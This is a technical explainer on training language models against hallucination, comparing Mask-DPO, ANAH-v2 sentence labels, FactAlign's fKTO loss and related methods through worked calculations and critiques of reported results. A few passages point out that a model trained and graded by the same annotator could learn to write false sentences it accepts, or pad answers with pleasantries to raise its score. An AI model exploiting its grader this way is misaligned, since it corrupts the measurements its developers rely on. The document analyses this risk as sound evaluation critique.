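| Token (smallest error) | "She was born in Warsaw" | "Literature" | "and won the Nobel Prize in" |

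A sentence label applies to both the birthplace and the prize. Under masking, labeling this sentence bad removes it from the loss in a chosen answer, so the model learns nothing from the correct birthplace. In a rejected answer, the sentence stays in the loss, and the birthplace is penalized along with the prize. The smallest-error label suits this sentence because "Physics" could have followed the same prefix. It suits a wholly invented event less well because changing one word would not correct it.

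Experiments favour the smaller units, by varying amounts. When Xie and colleagues averaged the signals of all claims in a sentence and gave every token the average, the mean score on four factuality benchmarks fell from 25.4 to 24.4. Li and colleagues found a much larger drop on financial questions, where penalizing whole false claims instead of the smallest errors lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 38.6. Q-Score is the share of answers without false claims, multiplied by the share with at least as many claims as the original model's answer. But BALTO also gives true tokens more total reward when it penalizes more tokens, so some of the drop may come from stronger updates.

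Copying a coarse score onto every token doesn't make the score precise. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, an 8-billion-parameter token-level detector beat a 72-billion-parameter model whose step scores were copied onto tokens by 30 to 57 points on five benchmarks.

### When a sentence counts as good

If a sentence has $n$ claims and the verdict $f_j$ is 1 for a supported claim and 0 otherwise, the usual rule is to call the sentence good when

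$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j \ge \tau .$$

The Curie sentence averages 0.5, so it is bad at a threshold $\tau$ of 1 and good at 0.5. Huang and Chen set the threshold at 1.0, so a single unsupported claim makes the whole sentence bad. (Their printed formula requires the average to exceed the threshold, which is impossible at 1.0, but their text makes the intention clear.)

The strict rule sacrifices more true content the more often true and false claims share a sentence. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences were mixed in this way. If every sentence had four claims, each independently supported with a probability of 58%, about 86% would be mixed. True claims therefore tend to occur together, as do false ones, which makes the sentence a better unit than it first appears.

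The strict rule also magnifies the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, a sentence with four true claims gets a bad label with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%. Requiring support for only three of the four claims cuts this to about 1%, but a sentence with one false claim would then usually be labeled good.

### ANAH-v2, a trained sentence annotator

Mask-DPO needs neither claim extraction nor a threshold because it gets its labels from a model that labels whole sentences directly. In *ANAH-v2*, Gu, Ji and colleagues (2024) built this model from InternLM2-7B. Given a question, one sentence of the answer and a reference document, the model first checks whether the sentence contains a checkable fact. It then extracts the relevant passages from the document and classifies the sentence by whether it agrees with them, contradicts them or goes beyond them. The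 possible labels are "no fact", "no hallucination", "contradictory" and "unverifiable". The first two count as good and the others as bad.

The training data began with about 12,000 sentences from *ANAH* (Ji, Gu and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 drafted their labels and people corrected them. The first version of the annotator labelled answers from 13 more models. A second version, trained on the enlarged set, labelled answers on new topics, and a third was trained on all the data, about 822,000 sentences. The label for each new sentence was the most common one among 32 judgments the annotator generated.

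On held-out ANAH sentences, accuracy over the four labels rose from 84.9% to 88.2% and then 89.6%, compared with 87.0% for GPT-4. Accuracy on the good-or-bad decision must be at least as high, because "contradictory" and "unverifiable" both count as bad, so confusing them isn't an error. ANAH-v2 scored 81.5% on HaluEval and 94.4% on HalluQA, two outside datasets that label complete answers. All these tests supplied a suitable reference document, so they don't measure accuracy when the system has to search for evidence.

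The choice of annotator may matter even without sentence masks. Ordinary DPO reached 68.4% on the ANAH test questions when ANAH-v2 ranked the training answers, and 56.8% when FActScore ranked them, as in FactTune. Gu and colleagues conclude in the Mask-DPO paper that the annotator has an obvious effect. However, ANAH-v2 also graded that test. With FActScore as the grader, the scores were much closer, at 23.4% and 22.7%.

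### Hard cases

Some sentences, such as "I hope my reply is helpful", contain no claims to check, so the average over their claims is undefined. Counting them as good, as ANAH-v2 does, lets padding raise an answer's score. An answer with one true and one false sentence scores 50%, and adding two pleasantries raises that to 75%. The effect is probably small in ordinary answers, because only about 2% of ANAH's sentences had no checkable fact, but training could encourage more such sentences. Wen and colleagues drop these sentences, while BALTO gives the tokens in them no factuality signal.

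Errors can also come from how sentences are combined. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that mixes facts about two men named Dick Hanley, a football figure and a swimmer. Wikipedia supports each claim about one man or the other, so factual precision is 100%, but the paragraph is misleading. ANAH-v2 could miss this too, because its input doesn't include the rest of the answer. Judging the claims together would expose the error, but the method would still need a rule for choosing which sentence to mark as wrong. The first sentence about the second man is a sensible choice, because the text before it is correct.

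When one error leads to another, a method can judge each sentence by itself or attribute later errors to the first one. *KCTS* (2023) trains a detector with every token after the first hallucinated one labeled as bad. This suits its purpose of abandoning a faulty draft during generation, but in preference training it would also penalize true statements that come later. Wen and colleagues judge each claim separately but give more informative claims a larger reward or penalty, on the grounds that critical errors can cause further ones.

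Ji and colleagues tried to measure this snowball effect. In English answers, a sentence was hallucinated 58.5% of the time after an earlier hallucination and 14.6% of the time otherwise. But the calculation appears to pool careful answers written with a reference document and unaided answers from a weaker model. About 9% of sentences were hallucinated in the first group and 57% in the second. If the two groups were equally common and hallucinations within each were independent, a second sentence would still be hallucinated 51% of the time after a hallucinated first sentence and 24% of the time otherwise. Most of the difference could therefore come from pooling the two groups.

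The last difficulty is that the search may find no evidence for a true claim. Most methods treat such a claim as false. Huang and Chen's checker has no third verdict, ANAH-v2 counts "unverifiable" as bad, and Wen and colleagues have a "vague" label but still give it a negative reward. In ANAH's unaided English answers, 33% of sentences were unverifiable and 24% contradicted the reference, so missing support accounted for more than half of the bad labels. Ji and colleagues reduced the risk of failed searches by retrying with a text window six times as long and then having people resolve the remaining cases. An automatic pipeline could instead leave unverifiable sentences out of the loss, which would avoid penalizing obscure true claims but would also leave fabrications that no source mentions unpenalized.

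### How label errors reach the training signal

In the earlier example with four-sentence answers, response-level DPO pushed 31% of sentences the wrong way. Suppose an annotator mislabels 20% of sentences at random, true and false alike, but the more accurate answer is still always chosen.

Masking keeps a sentence only if its label agrees with the direction of the push. Of every 100 sentences, DPO pushes 69 the right way, and the mask keeps 80% of these, or 55. It pushes 31 the wrong way, and the mask keeps the 20% that the annotator mislabelled, or 6. The share of kept sentences with a wrong push is

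$$\frac{0.31 \times 0.2}{0.31 \times 0.2 + 0.69 \times 0.8} \approx 0.10 .$$

Relabelling uses every sentence and follows only its label, so it pushes 20% of sentences the wrong way. Masking is more accurate because it pushes a sentence the wrong way only when the ranking and the label are both misleading. But it discards 39 sentences, including 14 that DPO was pushing the right way.

This advantage disappears if the same labels also rank the answers, as they do in Mask-DPO. A false sentence that the annotator accepts then makes its answer more likely to be preferred. In this example, where half the sentences are true, the ranking adds no information about a sentence beyond its label, and the share of wrong pushes under masking rises to 20%. Response-level training also gets worse.

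| Method | Ranking of answers | Right pushes per 100 sentences | Wrong pushes | Left out | Wrong share of those used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response-level DPO | correct | 69 | 31 | 0 | 31% |
| Masking | correct | 55 | 6 | 39 | 10% |
| Response-level DPO | by the noisy labels | 61 | 39 | 0 | 39% |
| Masking | by the noisy labels | 55 | 14 | 31 | 20% |
| Relabelling | not used | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% |

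Suppose an annotator is wrong 10% of the time, which is close to ANAH-v2's error rate on its own test set. Under masking, the wrong share would be about 5% if the ranking is correct and 10% if the ranking uses the same labels.

The calculation assumes that labelling errors are random, so they tend to cancel over many pairs. But an annotator that always accepts a particular myth will reinforce it every time. ANAH-v2's vote over 32 judgments removes much of the random variation, so the remaining errors are more likely to be systematic.

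The calculation also assumes that true and false sentences are equally common. If 90% of sentences are true and the annotator still mislabels 20% of each kind, 18 true sentences and 8 false ones in every 100 are labelled bad, so more than two thirds of the bad labels are wrong.

Li and colleagues tested the two kinds of error separately on the financial questions, where an average of 2.8% of an answer's tokens were hallucinated before training. Missing 20% of the false tokens lowered the Q-Score from 53.6 to 48.7, while marking 20% of the true tokens as false lowered it to 33.2. They conclude that penalizing true text by mistake does more harm than overlooking errors. But 20% of the true tokens is many more tokens than 20% of the false ones. In an answer of 1,000 tokens with 28 false ones, missing 20% leaves out about six penalties. If 300 tokens belong to true claims, mislabelling 20% of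 them adds 60 mistaken penalties, more than twice the number of false tokens.

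## Masking sentences out of the DPO loss

Mask-DPO, Gu and colleagues' method, keeps DPO's answer pairs and loss but leaves out the sentences whose probability a whole-answer label would move in the wrong direction. Gu and colleagues also trained a model on the same kind of pairs without the mask, so comparing the two models gives a fairly direct measure of what sentence labels add.

### From 32 answers to one pair

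For each training question, the model writes 32 answers, sampling each token from the 40 most probable ones at a temperature (degree of randomness) of 0.8. ANAH-v2, the sentence annotator described above, labels every sentence as good or bad. The answer with the highest share of good sentences becomes the chosen answer, and the one with the lowest share becomes the rejected answer.

Gu and colleagues discard a pair if the two answers are the same, if the chosen answer has no correct sentence, or if the rejected answer has no wrong one. Without the last two filters, masking could leave one side of a pair empty, and the loss would no longer compare two answers.

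Picking the best and worst of 32 answers already removes much of the noise in the whole-answer label. On the test questions, the best of 32 answers from the untrained model scored 76%, compared with 48% for a single answer. If the worst answer is as far below the average as the best is above it, the worst would score about 19%. The chosen answers would then be about 24% wrong and the rejected ones about 19% right, so the mask would remove roughly a fifth of all sentences.

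### The masked sums

Let $g_i = 1$ if the annotator accepts sentence $s_i$ and $g_i = 0$ if it doesn't. With $\rho(s_i)$ as the sentence's log-ratio, the two masked sums are

$$M_w = \sum_{s_i \in y_w} g_i\,\rho(s_i), \qquad M_l = \sum_{s_j \in y_l} (1 - g_j)\,\rho(s_j),$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta M_w - \beta M_l\bigr).$$

The masked DPO loss includes only the correct sentences of the chosen answer and the wrong sentences of the rejected answer. It equals the ordinary DPO loss when every sentence of the chosen answer is correct and every sentence of the rejected answer is wrong.

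In the earlier worked example with answers A and B, the mask drops three of the ten sentences, the false A5 and the true B1 and B2. The remaining log-ratios add up to 4 for A (1, 2, 1 and 0) and −2 for B (−1, 0 and −1). With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (4 + 2) = 0.6$ and the loss is about 0.44. Under ordinary DPO, the margin is 0.7 and the loss is about 0.40.

The mask also changes the weight the loss puts on the seven remaining sentences. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes this effect for any hard mask. If the kept text contributes $k$ to the margin and the dropped text contributes $h$, masking changes the shared factor from $\sigma(-k-h)$ to $\sigma(-k)$. Here $k$ is 0.6, and $h$ is 0.1 because A5 had added 0.3 to the margin and the true sentences in B had subtracted 0.2. The weight on each remaining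 token rises from 0.033 to 0.035. The change is small in this pair, but learning A5 no longer reduces the weight on the false sentences in B.

A sentence's probability can still change when its weight is zero, because all of a model's predictions depend on the same parameters. An update for A4 can therefore change the probability of A5. The mask only stops the loss from rewarding that change. The dropped sentences also remain in the context for predicting later ones.

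### What the mask added

The main experiment trains Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for three epochs on 8,046 questions, three on each of 2,682 topics, and tests it on 177 questions about other topics. ANAH-v2 grades the test answers by sentence, and FActScore grades them by claim. The FActScore claim counts below are averages per answer.

| Model | ANAH-v2 score | Good sentences | Bad sentences | FActScore | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
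|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.19% | 461 | 476 | 19.43% | 5.95 | 21.29 |
| DPO | 68.44% | 447 | 206 | 23.43% | 5.71 | 18.98 |
| Mask-DPO | 77.53% | 548 | 161 | 25.56% | 5.90 | 18.59 |

Ordinary DPO supplied about two thirds of the improvement on each measure, 19.3 of 28.3 points on the ANAH-v2 score and 4.0 of 6.1 points on FActScore. The mask added the other 9.1 and 2.1 points.

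The two graders differ far more on the size of the improvement than on how to divide it. Mask-DPO removed two thirds of the errors according to ANAH-v2, but according to FActScore it removed only 13% of the unsupported claims and left the number of supported ones unchanged. ANAH-v2 was used to choose the training pairs, set the masks and grade the result, so a model that learned to write false sentences ANAH-v2 accepts would also score well. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this risk and added FActScore because of it. The FActScore gain shows that the model did more than learn to exploit ANAH-v2's mistakes, but not how much of the 28-point gain on ANAH-v2 is real.

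FActScore may also understate the improvement. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article, they found support for only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Such a strict check counts many true claims as errors, and factuality training is not meant to remove true claims.

The FActScore result is weak evidence that the mask itself helps. Gu and colleagues report means over five repetitions but no measure of spread. If scores had a standard deviation of 20 points across questions, the standard error of the difference between two independent sets of 177 answers would be about 2.1 points, as large as the gain. Both models answered the same questions, which should reduce the error, but the paper gives no paired comparison.

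Mask-DPO also produced 101 more good sentences than ordinary DPO, as it should if the mask protects true statements, but this difference may have little to do with the mask. Sampling the training answers at a temperature of 0.75 instead of 0.8 gave 733 good sentences instead of 548, with almost the same overall score, so answer length evidently varies a good deal between similar runs.

Gu and colleagues did not test a mask that removes equally many sentences at random, which would show whether the factual labels matter or whether training on less text helps by itself. Their closest comparison is with SePO, which selects tokens with a reward model trained on other data. SePO scored 58.45%, well below ordinary DPO, so selecting tokens with a poorly matched signal can hurt performance. TDPO, which constrains each token's drift from the reference model without using factual labels, reached 70.95%.

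### More topics, and answers in the model's own words

The source of the training answers affected the score more than the mask did. When InternLM2-7B, a different model, wrote both answers in each pair, Llama's score after training was 59.43% instead of 77.53%. In another variant, Llama wrote the chosen answers with the reference document in the prompt and the rejected answers without it. Its score was then 39.43%, almost ten points below the untrained model's.

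The chosen answers in that variant should have been more accurate, but the trained model wrote more than twice as many sentences as before and got most of them wrong. Gu and colleagues suggest the difference between the two prompts caused the harm. Lin and colleagues saw a similar drop in their pilot study for FLAME and blamed facts that were new to the model. A mask can't prevent this, because it is based on whether a sentence is true, not on whether its facts are new to the model.

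The sampling temperature also had a large effect. The final score was 65.3% at 0.25, where the 32 answers are more alike. It was 68.0% at 0.5, 76.0% at 0.75 and 74.2% at 1.0. A poor choice of temperature can therefore lower the score by more than the nine points that the mask adds.

Gu and colleagues then compared two ways of shrinking the training set, by removing whole topics or by asking fewer questions about each topic.

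| Training questions | Fewer topics, three questions each | All 2,682 topics, fewer questions each |
|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.04% | 69.03% |
| 5,364 | 71.56% | 73.03% |
| 8,046 | 77.53% | 77.53% |

With the same number of questions, covering more topics raised the score by 4.0 points in the first comparison and 1.5 in the second. Gu and colleagues also note that adding topics brought larger gains than adding questions. This is not separate evidence, because both columns end at the same model, so the one that starts lower must rise by more.

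The table also shows that Mask-DPO with one question per topic reached 69.03%, slightly above the 68.44% that ordinary DPO reached with three times as many questions. This fits the earlier averaging argument that finer labels reduce the number of pairs needed. If that argument is right, the gap between the two methods should also shrink as data grows, at least where errors are scattered at random. Gu and colleagues did not train ordinary DPO on the smaller sets, so this prediction is untested.

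### Fewer errors and fewer facts in biographies

Gu and colleagues also tested the model on 183 requests for biographies, a task absent from its training data. They graded the responses only with FActScore because ANAH-v2 had not been trained on biographies. The F1@20 column below is approximate because it is calculated from the averages in the other columns.

| Model | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | FActScore | F1@20 |
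|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% | 0.45 |
| FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% | 0.51 |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained | 23.58 | 31.59 | 40.47% | 0.58 |

Mask-DPO halved the unsupported claims, but it also removed more than a quarter of the supported ones. Biographies shrank from 48 claims to 27, and about five of the 21 lost claims were supported. Supported claims made up 35% of the original claims but only 22% of the net loss, so the model dropped unsupported claims disproportionately, though the higher precision still came partly from making fewer claims.

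The trained 8-billion-parameter model, which the paper describes as close to the 70-billion-parameter one, is close only in precision. The larger model's output contains almost twice as many supported facts.

FactTune, the response-level method, is only 1.4 points behind in precision and keeps nearly four more supported claims. Its F1@K is higher when $K$ is above about 13. FactTune had an advantage in this test because it used FActScore to rank its training answers, whereas Mask-DPO used ANAH-v2. It is unknown whether the mask itself helps on biographies, because isolating its effect would require a comparison with ordinary DPO trained on ANAH-v2 labels, and Gu and colleagues report no biography result for that model.

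One example in the paper, a question about what a hei-tiki (a Māori pendant) is, shows what shorter and safer answers can look like. Before training, the model correctly states that carvers make the pendant from greenstone. After training, its answer omits the material, repeats several times that the pendant is important to Māori culture, introduces "some key facts" and ends with a line hoping that the reader finds it helpful. ANAH-v2 labels sentences without facts as good, so the mask leaves them in the chosen answers and the loss makes them more probable.

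Gu and colleagues checked writing quality by measuring the answers' perplexity under GPT-2, an early language model. Perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text, fell from 44.2 to 34.9, and they conclude that quality did not suffer. But bland or formulaic writing would also lower perplexity. Results on other abilities were mixed. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 52.7% to 47.7%, while accuracy on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, rose from 26.8% to 31.8%.

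### Whether training changed what the model knows

None of the test topics appear in the training questions, so the model can't have learned the answers from the labels. To explain the improvement, Gu and colleagues hypothesize that each model stores knowledge in its own network of topics, with related topics close together. In their account, a model hallucinates when it confuses a topic with its neighbours. Training on one topic would sharpen its boundaries and, through the network, those of nearby topics.

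To test this, they divided the training topics into a half nearer to the test topics and a half farther away, measured by the model's own internal representations. Training on the near half gave 73.43% and training on the far half gave 68.94%. When the distances came from other models, the gap was below one point, about the same as between two random halves. InternLM2-7B showed a similar but weaker pattern, with a gap of 2.4 points when the distances came from its own representations and at most 1.3 otherwise.

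The pattern fits the hypothesis, but each gap comes from a single split. When the researchers grouped Llama's training data by question instead of topic, the gap was only 0.2 points. They infer that the network consists of topics, not questions, but the 4.5-point gap may instead have been partly luck.

Their second test samples many answers to each test question and keeps the best one, as judged by ANAH-v2.

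| Answers sampled | Before training | After Mask-DPO | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.79% | 70.67% | 22.9 |
| 16 | 73.38% | 89.80% | 16.4 |
| 32 | 76.30% | 90.53% | 14.2 |
| 64 | 76.93% | 92.81% | 15.9 |
| 128 | 79.42% | 93.47% | 14.1 |
| 256 | 80.98% | 94.09% | 13.1 |

The test is meant to show whether training added new good answers or only made existing ones more probable. If it only made them more probable, the untrained model would catch up when given enough attempts, as earlier work had found in mathematics. Gu and colleagues write that the gap "does not gradually converge" and conclude that training changed the model's knowledge structure and not just its output probabilities.

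The gap between the trained and untrained models narrows from 22.9 to 13.1 points, but the trained model's errors fall from 56% of the untrained model's to 31%. Whether the trained model's advantage shrinks or grows therefore depends partly on the scale used.

Even a constant gap would not support the conclusion. Suppose the untrained model gives a fully correct answer to some question once in a thousand attempts. The chance of finding that answer among 256 samples is about 23%. If training only makes the answer ten times as likely, the chance rises to 92%. A large gap can therefore remain at 256 samples even though both models can produce the same answers. The best answer by ANAH-v2's standard may also just be one that makes few specific claims.

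The third piece of evidence comes from 200 training pairs. After training, the names and things mentioned in the chosen answers were closer to their topic in the model's representations, and those in the rejected answers were farther away. Training on those pairs should have roughly this effect, and the result doesn't show what happens on new topics.

A simpler explanation is that the model learned to leave out details it is unsure of. This would carry over to new topics even if the model knew no more about them. It would also explain why unsupported claims fell on both the ANAH questions and the biographies, while supported claims, which better knowledge should have increased, stayed level on the ANAH questions and fell on the biographies.

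### Errors that stay in the prefix

Masking a sentence removes it from the loss, but later sentences are still conditioned on it. If the second sentence of a chosen answer is false and masked, the sentences after it still train the model to write good continuations of an error it should avoid. The later sentences of a rejected answer have a similar problem. They may be wrong only because they build on an earlier error, in which case training penalizes continuations that the model would rarely write after a correct beginning.

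Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* that Mask-DPO masks text without fully considering how that text affects learning. They study models that describe images, where a hallucination is a mention of an object that isn't in the picture. Each of their training pairs consists of a true sentence and a false one that follow the same earlier sentences, and only those two sentences enter the loss.

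Peng and colleagues varied only the earlier sentences and found that these affected the hallucination rate even though they were outside the loss. The untrained model hallucinated in 52.7% of its descriptions. After training, the rate was 4.3% when the earlier sentences were free of hallucinations, 8.6% when the model had written them in its usual way, and 14.3% when they contained hallucinations.

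The experiment is only indirect evidence about Mask-DPO, because Peng and colleagues used images and a different kind of pair, and did not train a model with Mask-DPO. Training removed most of the hallucinations even in their worst condition, so errors in the prefix make training less effective but don't prevent it from working. However, by the estimate above, about a quarter of the sentences in Mask-DPO's chosen answers are wrong, which means many of the correct sentences must follow at least one error. One remedy would be to cut off each chosen answer at its first error, but this would also remove the true sentences after it.

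### Value terms that no longer cancel

The masked loss looks like the DPO loss with a few terms missing, but the missing terms matter for the theory. In the token-level account of Rafailov and colleagues, a sentence's implicit reward $\beta\rho(s_i)$ in an ideally trained model is its own reward $r(s_i)$ plus the change in expected future reward, $V(h_{i+1}) - V(h_i)$. Over a complete answer these changes telescope to $-V(x)$, which is the same for both answers. If a mask removes a set of sentences $D$, the sum over the remaining sentences is

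$$\sum_{i \notin D} \beta\rho(s_i) = \sum_{i \notin D} r(s_i) \;-\; V(x) \;-\; \sum_{i \in D}\bigl[V(h_{i+1}) - V(h_i)\bigr].$$

$V(x)$ still cancels between the answers. The last sum doesn't, because the two answers have different dropped sentences with different prefixes.

The earlier example with two-sentence answers shows how large the leftover is. Both openings are true, but errors usually follow the risky opening and rarely follow the safe one. Suppose the chosen answer is the safe opening followed by a correct second sentence, and the rejected answer is the risky opening followed by a false second sentence.

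| Sentence | Own reward | Implicit reward in the ideal model | Under the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: safe opening | 1 | 0.48 | kept |
| Chosen: correct second sentence | 1 | 0.09 | kept |
| Rejected: risky opening | 1 | −0.94 | dropped |
| Rejected: false second sentence | −1 | −0.49 | kept |

Without the mask, the margin is $0.57 - (-1.43) = 2$, which equals the difference between the answers' total rewards. With the mask, the margin is $0.57 - (-0.49) = 1.06$, although the rewards of the kept sentences differ by $2 - (-1) = 3$. The 1.94 shortfall is the drop in expected future reward, from 1.43 to −0.51, caused by the risky opening.

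The masked margin is therefore not the difference in reward between two answers, or between their kept parts. So minimizing the loss on ideal preference data is no longer guaranteed to yield the best model for the underlying reward, as it is in standard DPO.

Zhao and colleagues face the same difficulty with graded token weights and therefore call their loss an approximation. In their derivation, a token's weight is inversely related to the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference model, so a weight of zero would mean an infinitely strong penalty that holds the token at its original probability. In Mask-DPO, by contrast, no term restrains how far a sentence's probability drifts once the sentence is removed from the loss. Zhao and colleagues also limit the leftover terms by bounding the weights and setting their average within each answer to one, whereas Mask-DPO does not rescale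 what remains.

The gradient of the masked loss still raises the probability of correct sentences in the chosen answer and lowers that of wrong sentences in the rejected one. Ordinary DPO did not meet the conditions of its guarantee in this experiment either, because answers were ranked by their share of good sentences and training used at most one pair per question. A developer can reasonably treat the masked loss as a practical way of contrasting good and bad sentences, and judge it by its results.

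In practice, masking removes indirect credit. Ordinary DPO can learn to avoid a true opening that usually leads to errors, such as the sentence about the composer's studies. Mask-DPO judges each sentence by its own truth, so it masks such an opening in rejected answers. This avoids penalizing a true statement, but it also loses one way to prevent the errors that tend to follow it.

### Other masks, and a response-level rival

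Later work with hard masks mostly selects text by some property other than truth, with mixed results. Saini and colleagues mask about 50 of the most frequent kinds of token, such as commas and "the", in both answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness, this raised the rate at which a judge preferred Llama-3-8B's answers from 50.4% to 53.1%. Masking about 25 kinds lowered the rate to 48.2%, and masking about 100 lowered it to 42.7%. The gains from a hard mask can evidently depend on a narrow choice of what to remove.

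Masking 50 randomly chosen kinds of token made almost no difference, with a rate of 50.2%. This suggests that a mask needs a good criterion, but most kinds of token are rare, so the random mask probably removed very little text.

*TD-DPO* (2026), a method for making models less sycophantic in conversations about autism therapy, reports a less favourable result from an ablation that gives zero weight to every token the chosen and rejected answers share. The main benchmark score fell from 92.3 to 87.9, and the outputs became longer and more repetitive. *TD-DPO* concludes that shared tokens anchor the context, but the decline could also have occurred because the loss no longer kept the masked tokens' probabilities from drifting. Mask-DPO masks whole sentences rather than scattered words, and neither experiment measured factuality, so both are only a reason to check fluency as well as accuracy.

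In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) object to Mask-DPO's need for fine-grained labels and to its training overhead. Their alternative, F-DPO, gives each answer a single label, factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the other is factual, F-DPO swaps which one is preferred. When exactly one answer is factual, it also requires a larger margin between the two.

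On Qwen3-8B, F-DPO lowered the share of answers with noticeable errors from 42.4% to 8.4%, compared with 30.2% for ordinary DPO. On Gemma-2-2B it raised the share from 9.8% to 11.6%, although the paper reports improvements for all seven models. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so this evaluation also has the problem of a shared annotator and grader. Chaduvula and colleagues did not run Mask-DPO, and their ordinary DPO baseline used general preferences instead of factuality rankings. Their results therefore can't show whether response-level labels work as well as masking sentences.

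Their complaint about the resources required is only partly fair. Labelling 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions is a lot of work, since it means judging more than a million sentences. But Gu and colleagues' ordinary DPO run needed the same judgments to rank its answers. Once those labels exist, the mask requires no further annotation, and multiplying some log-ratios by zero adds almost no computation to training.

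## Labelling each sentence as good or bad without pairs

Mask-DPO doesn't discourage the false sentences in a chosen answer or encourage the true ones in a rejected answer. Doing so requires a loss that accepts a separate label for each sentence. DPO is poorly suited to this because it compares two continuations of the same prefix, and sampled answers usually diverge within their first sentence. In the earlier example, A2 and B2 follow different text, so they don't form a valid pair. FactAlign (Huang and Chen, 2024) instead uses an algorithm that doesn't need pairs.

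### KTO

Kahneman–Tversky optimization, or KTO, needs only a good or bad label for each output. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, the outcome is an answer's log-ratio $\rho(y)$. The reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the model's own outputs, a measure of how far the model has drifted from the reference model. The loss on one answer is

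$$\ell(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_g\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(z_0 - \rho(y))\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is good,} \\ \lambda_b\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(\rho(y) - z_0)\bigr) & \text{if } y \text{ is bad,} \end{cases}$$

where the weights $\lambda_g$ and $\lambda_b$ are normally 1. The loss falls as good answers rise above the reference point and bad ones sink below it. If the model makes a good answer more probable through a crude change that affects all its outputs, $z_0$ rises too and the loss doesn't improve.

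KTO estimates $z_0$ by matching each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, averaging the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs, and setting the average to zero if it is negative. This avoids sampling new outputs, which would be slow.

With $u = \beta(\rho(y) - z_0)$, the push on each token of an answer has the weight

$$\lambda\,\beta\,\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u),$$

where $\lambda$ is $\lambda_g$ or $\lambda_b$. This weight peaks at $\lambda\beta/4$ when $u$ is zero and shrinks in both directions. DPO, by contrast, pushes hardest when the model ranks a pair the wrong way round. As Ethayarajh and colleagues point out, KTO in effect ignores examples with extreme log-ratios. That helps if their labels are wrong, but it can also mean neglecting examples that are hard to learn and important.

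KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though the researchers had split the preference pairs into single labelled answers. It also works with unequal numbers of good and bad examples. A Llama-7B model still did better with KTO than with DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good answers and gave the rest more weight. This matters when labelling sentences, because an answer rarely contains equal numbers of true and false ones.

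### The FactAlign loss

Huang and Chen call their sentence-level version fKTO. It treats each sentence as a complete output and everything before it as the prompt. For an answer with $N$ sentences, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(s_i \mid x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + 2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fKTO}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}}$ is the ordinary KTO loss on the whole answer. In the format of Huang and Chen's published code, each training example has one true-or-false label for the answer and another for every sentence. A sentence is good only if the evidence supports all its claims (a threshold of 1.0). An answer is good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, a threshold that made good and bad answers about equally common.

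The constant $\beta$ is 0.1 for answers and 0.5 for sentences. A whole answer's log-ratio is the sum of its sentences' log-ratios, so it is normally larger than a single sentence's. Huang and Chen therefore reason that sentences need a larger multiplier to have a similar effect. In the earlier example, answer A has a total log-ratio of 7, or 1.4 per sentence, and both 7 × 0.1 and 1.4 × 0.5 equal 0.7. The exact value of the sentence $\beta$ made little difference in their tests. After one round of training, F1@100 was 75.9 at 0.1, 77.1 at 0.5 and 75.1 at 1.0.

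### Answers A and B again

The sentence loss uses all ten sentences of the worked example, pushing six up and four down. Masking leaves out three of them.

| Sentences | Verdict | DPO | Mask-DPO | fKTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1–A4 | correct | up | up | up |
| A5 | wrong | up | ignored | down |
| B1, B2 | correct | down | ignored | up |
| B3–B5 | wrong | down | down | down |

FactAlign also has a whole-answer loss, which pushes in the same directions as DPO if A counts as good and B as bad. The two losses therefore conflict on A5, B1 and B2. With both reference points at zero and all $\lambda$ weights at 1, the whole-answer loss pushes A5 up with a weight of 0.022 and the sentence loss pushes it down with a weight of 0.030. A5, which is false, loses probability only slowly because its log-ratio has already risen to 3, where KTO's push is weaker. At a log-ratio of zero, the downward weight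 would be 0.050. For B1 and B2, the difference is larger: the sentence loss pushes them up with a weight of 0.047, and the whole-answer loss pushes them down with a weight of 0.025.

Whether a false sentence in a good answer becomes more or less probable depends on the answer's length, because the sentence loss is an average over sentences. At the start of training, in an answer of $N$ sentences, the sentence loss has a weight of $0.25/N$ on each token, while the whole-answer loss has a weight of 0.025 at any length. The two weights are equal at ten sentences. In longer answers, the whole-answer loss has the larger weight, so the false sentence still becomes more probable.

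FactAlign's answers were probably longer than that. Its smallest model's answers averaged 67 claims before training, which would be about 15 sentences if each sentence had 4.4 claims, the average Min and colleagues found for ChatGPT. If the code follows the printed formula, the sentence labels would at first have weakened the mistaken pushes without reversing them. The sentence labels could still have determined the average direction, because the whole-answer pushes partly cancel out when half the answers are good.

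### Rewarding true sentences in a bad answer

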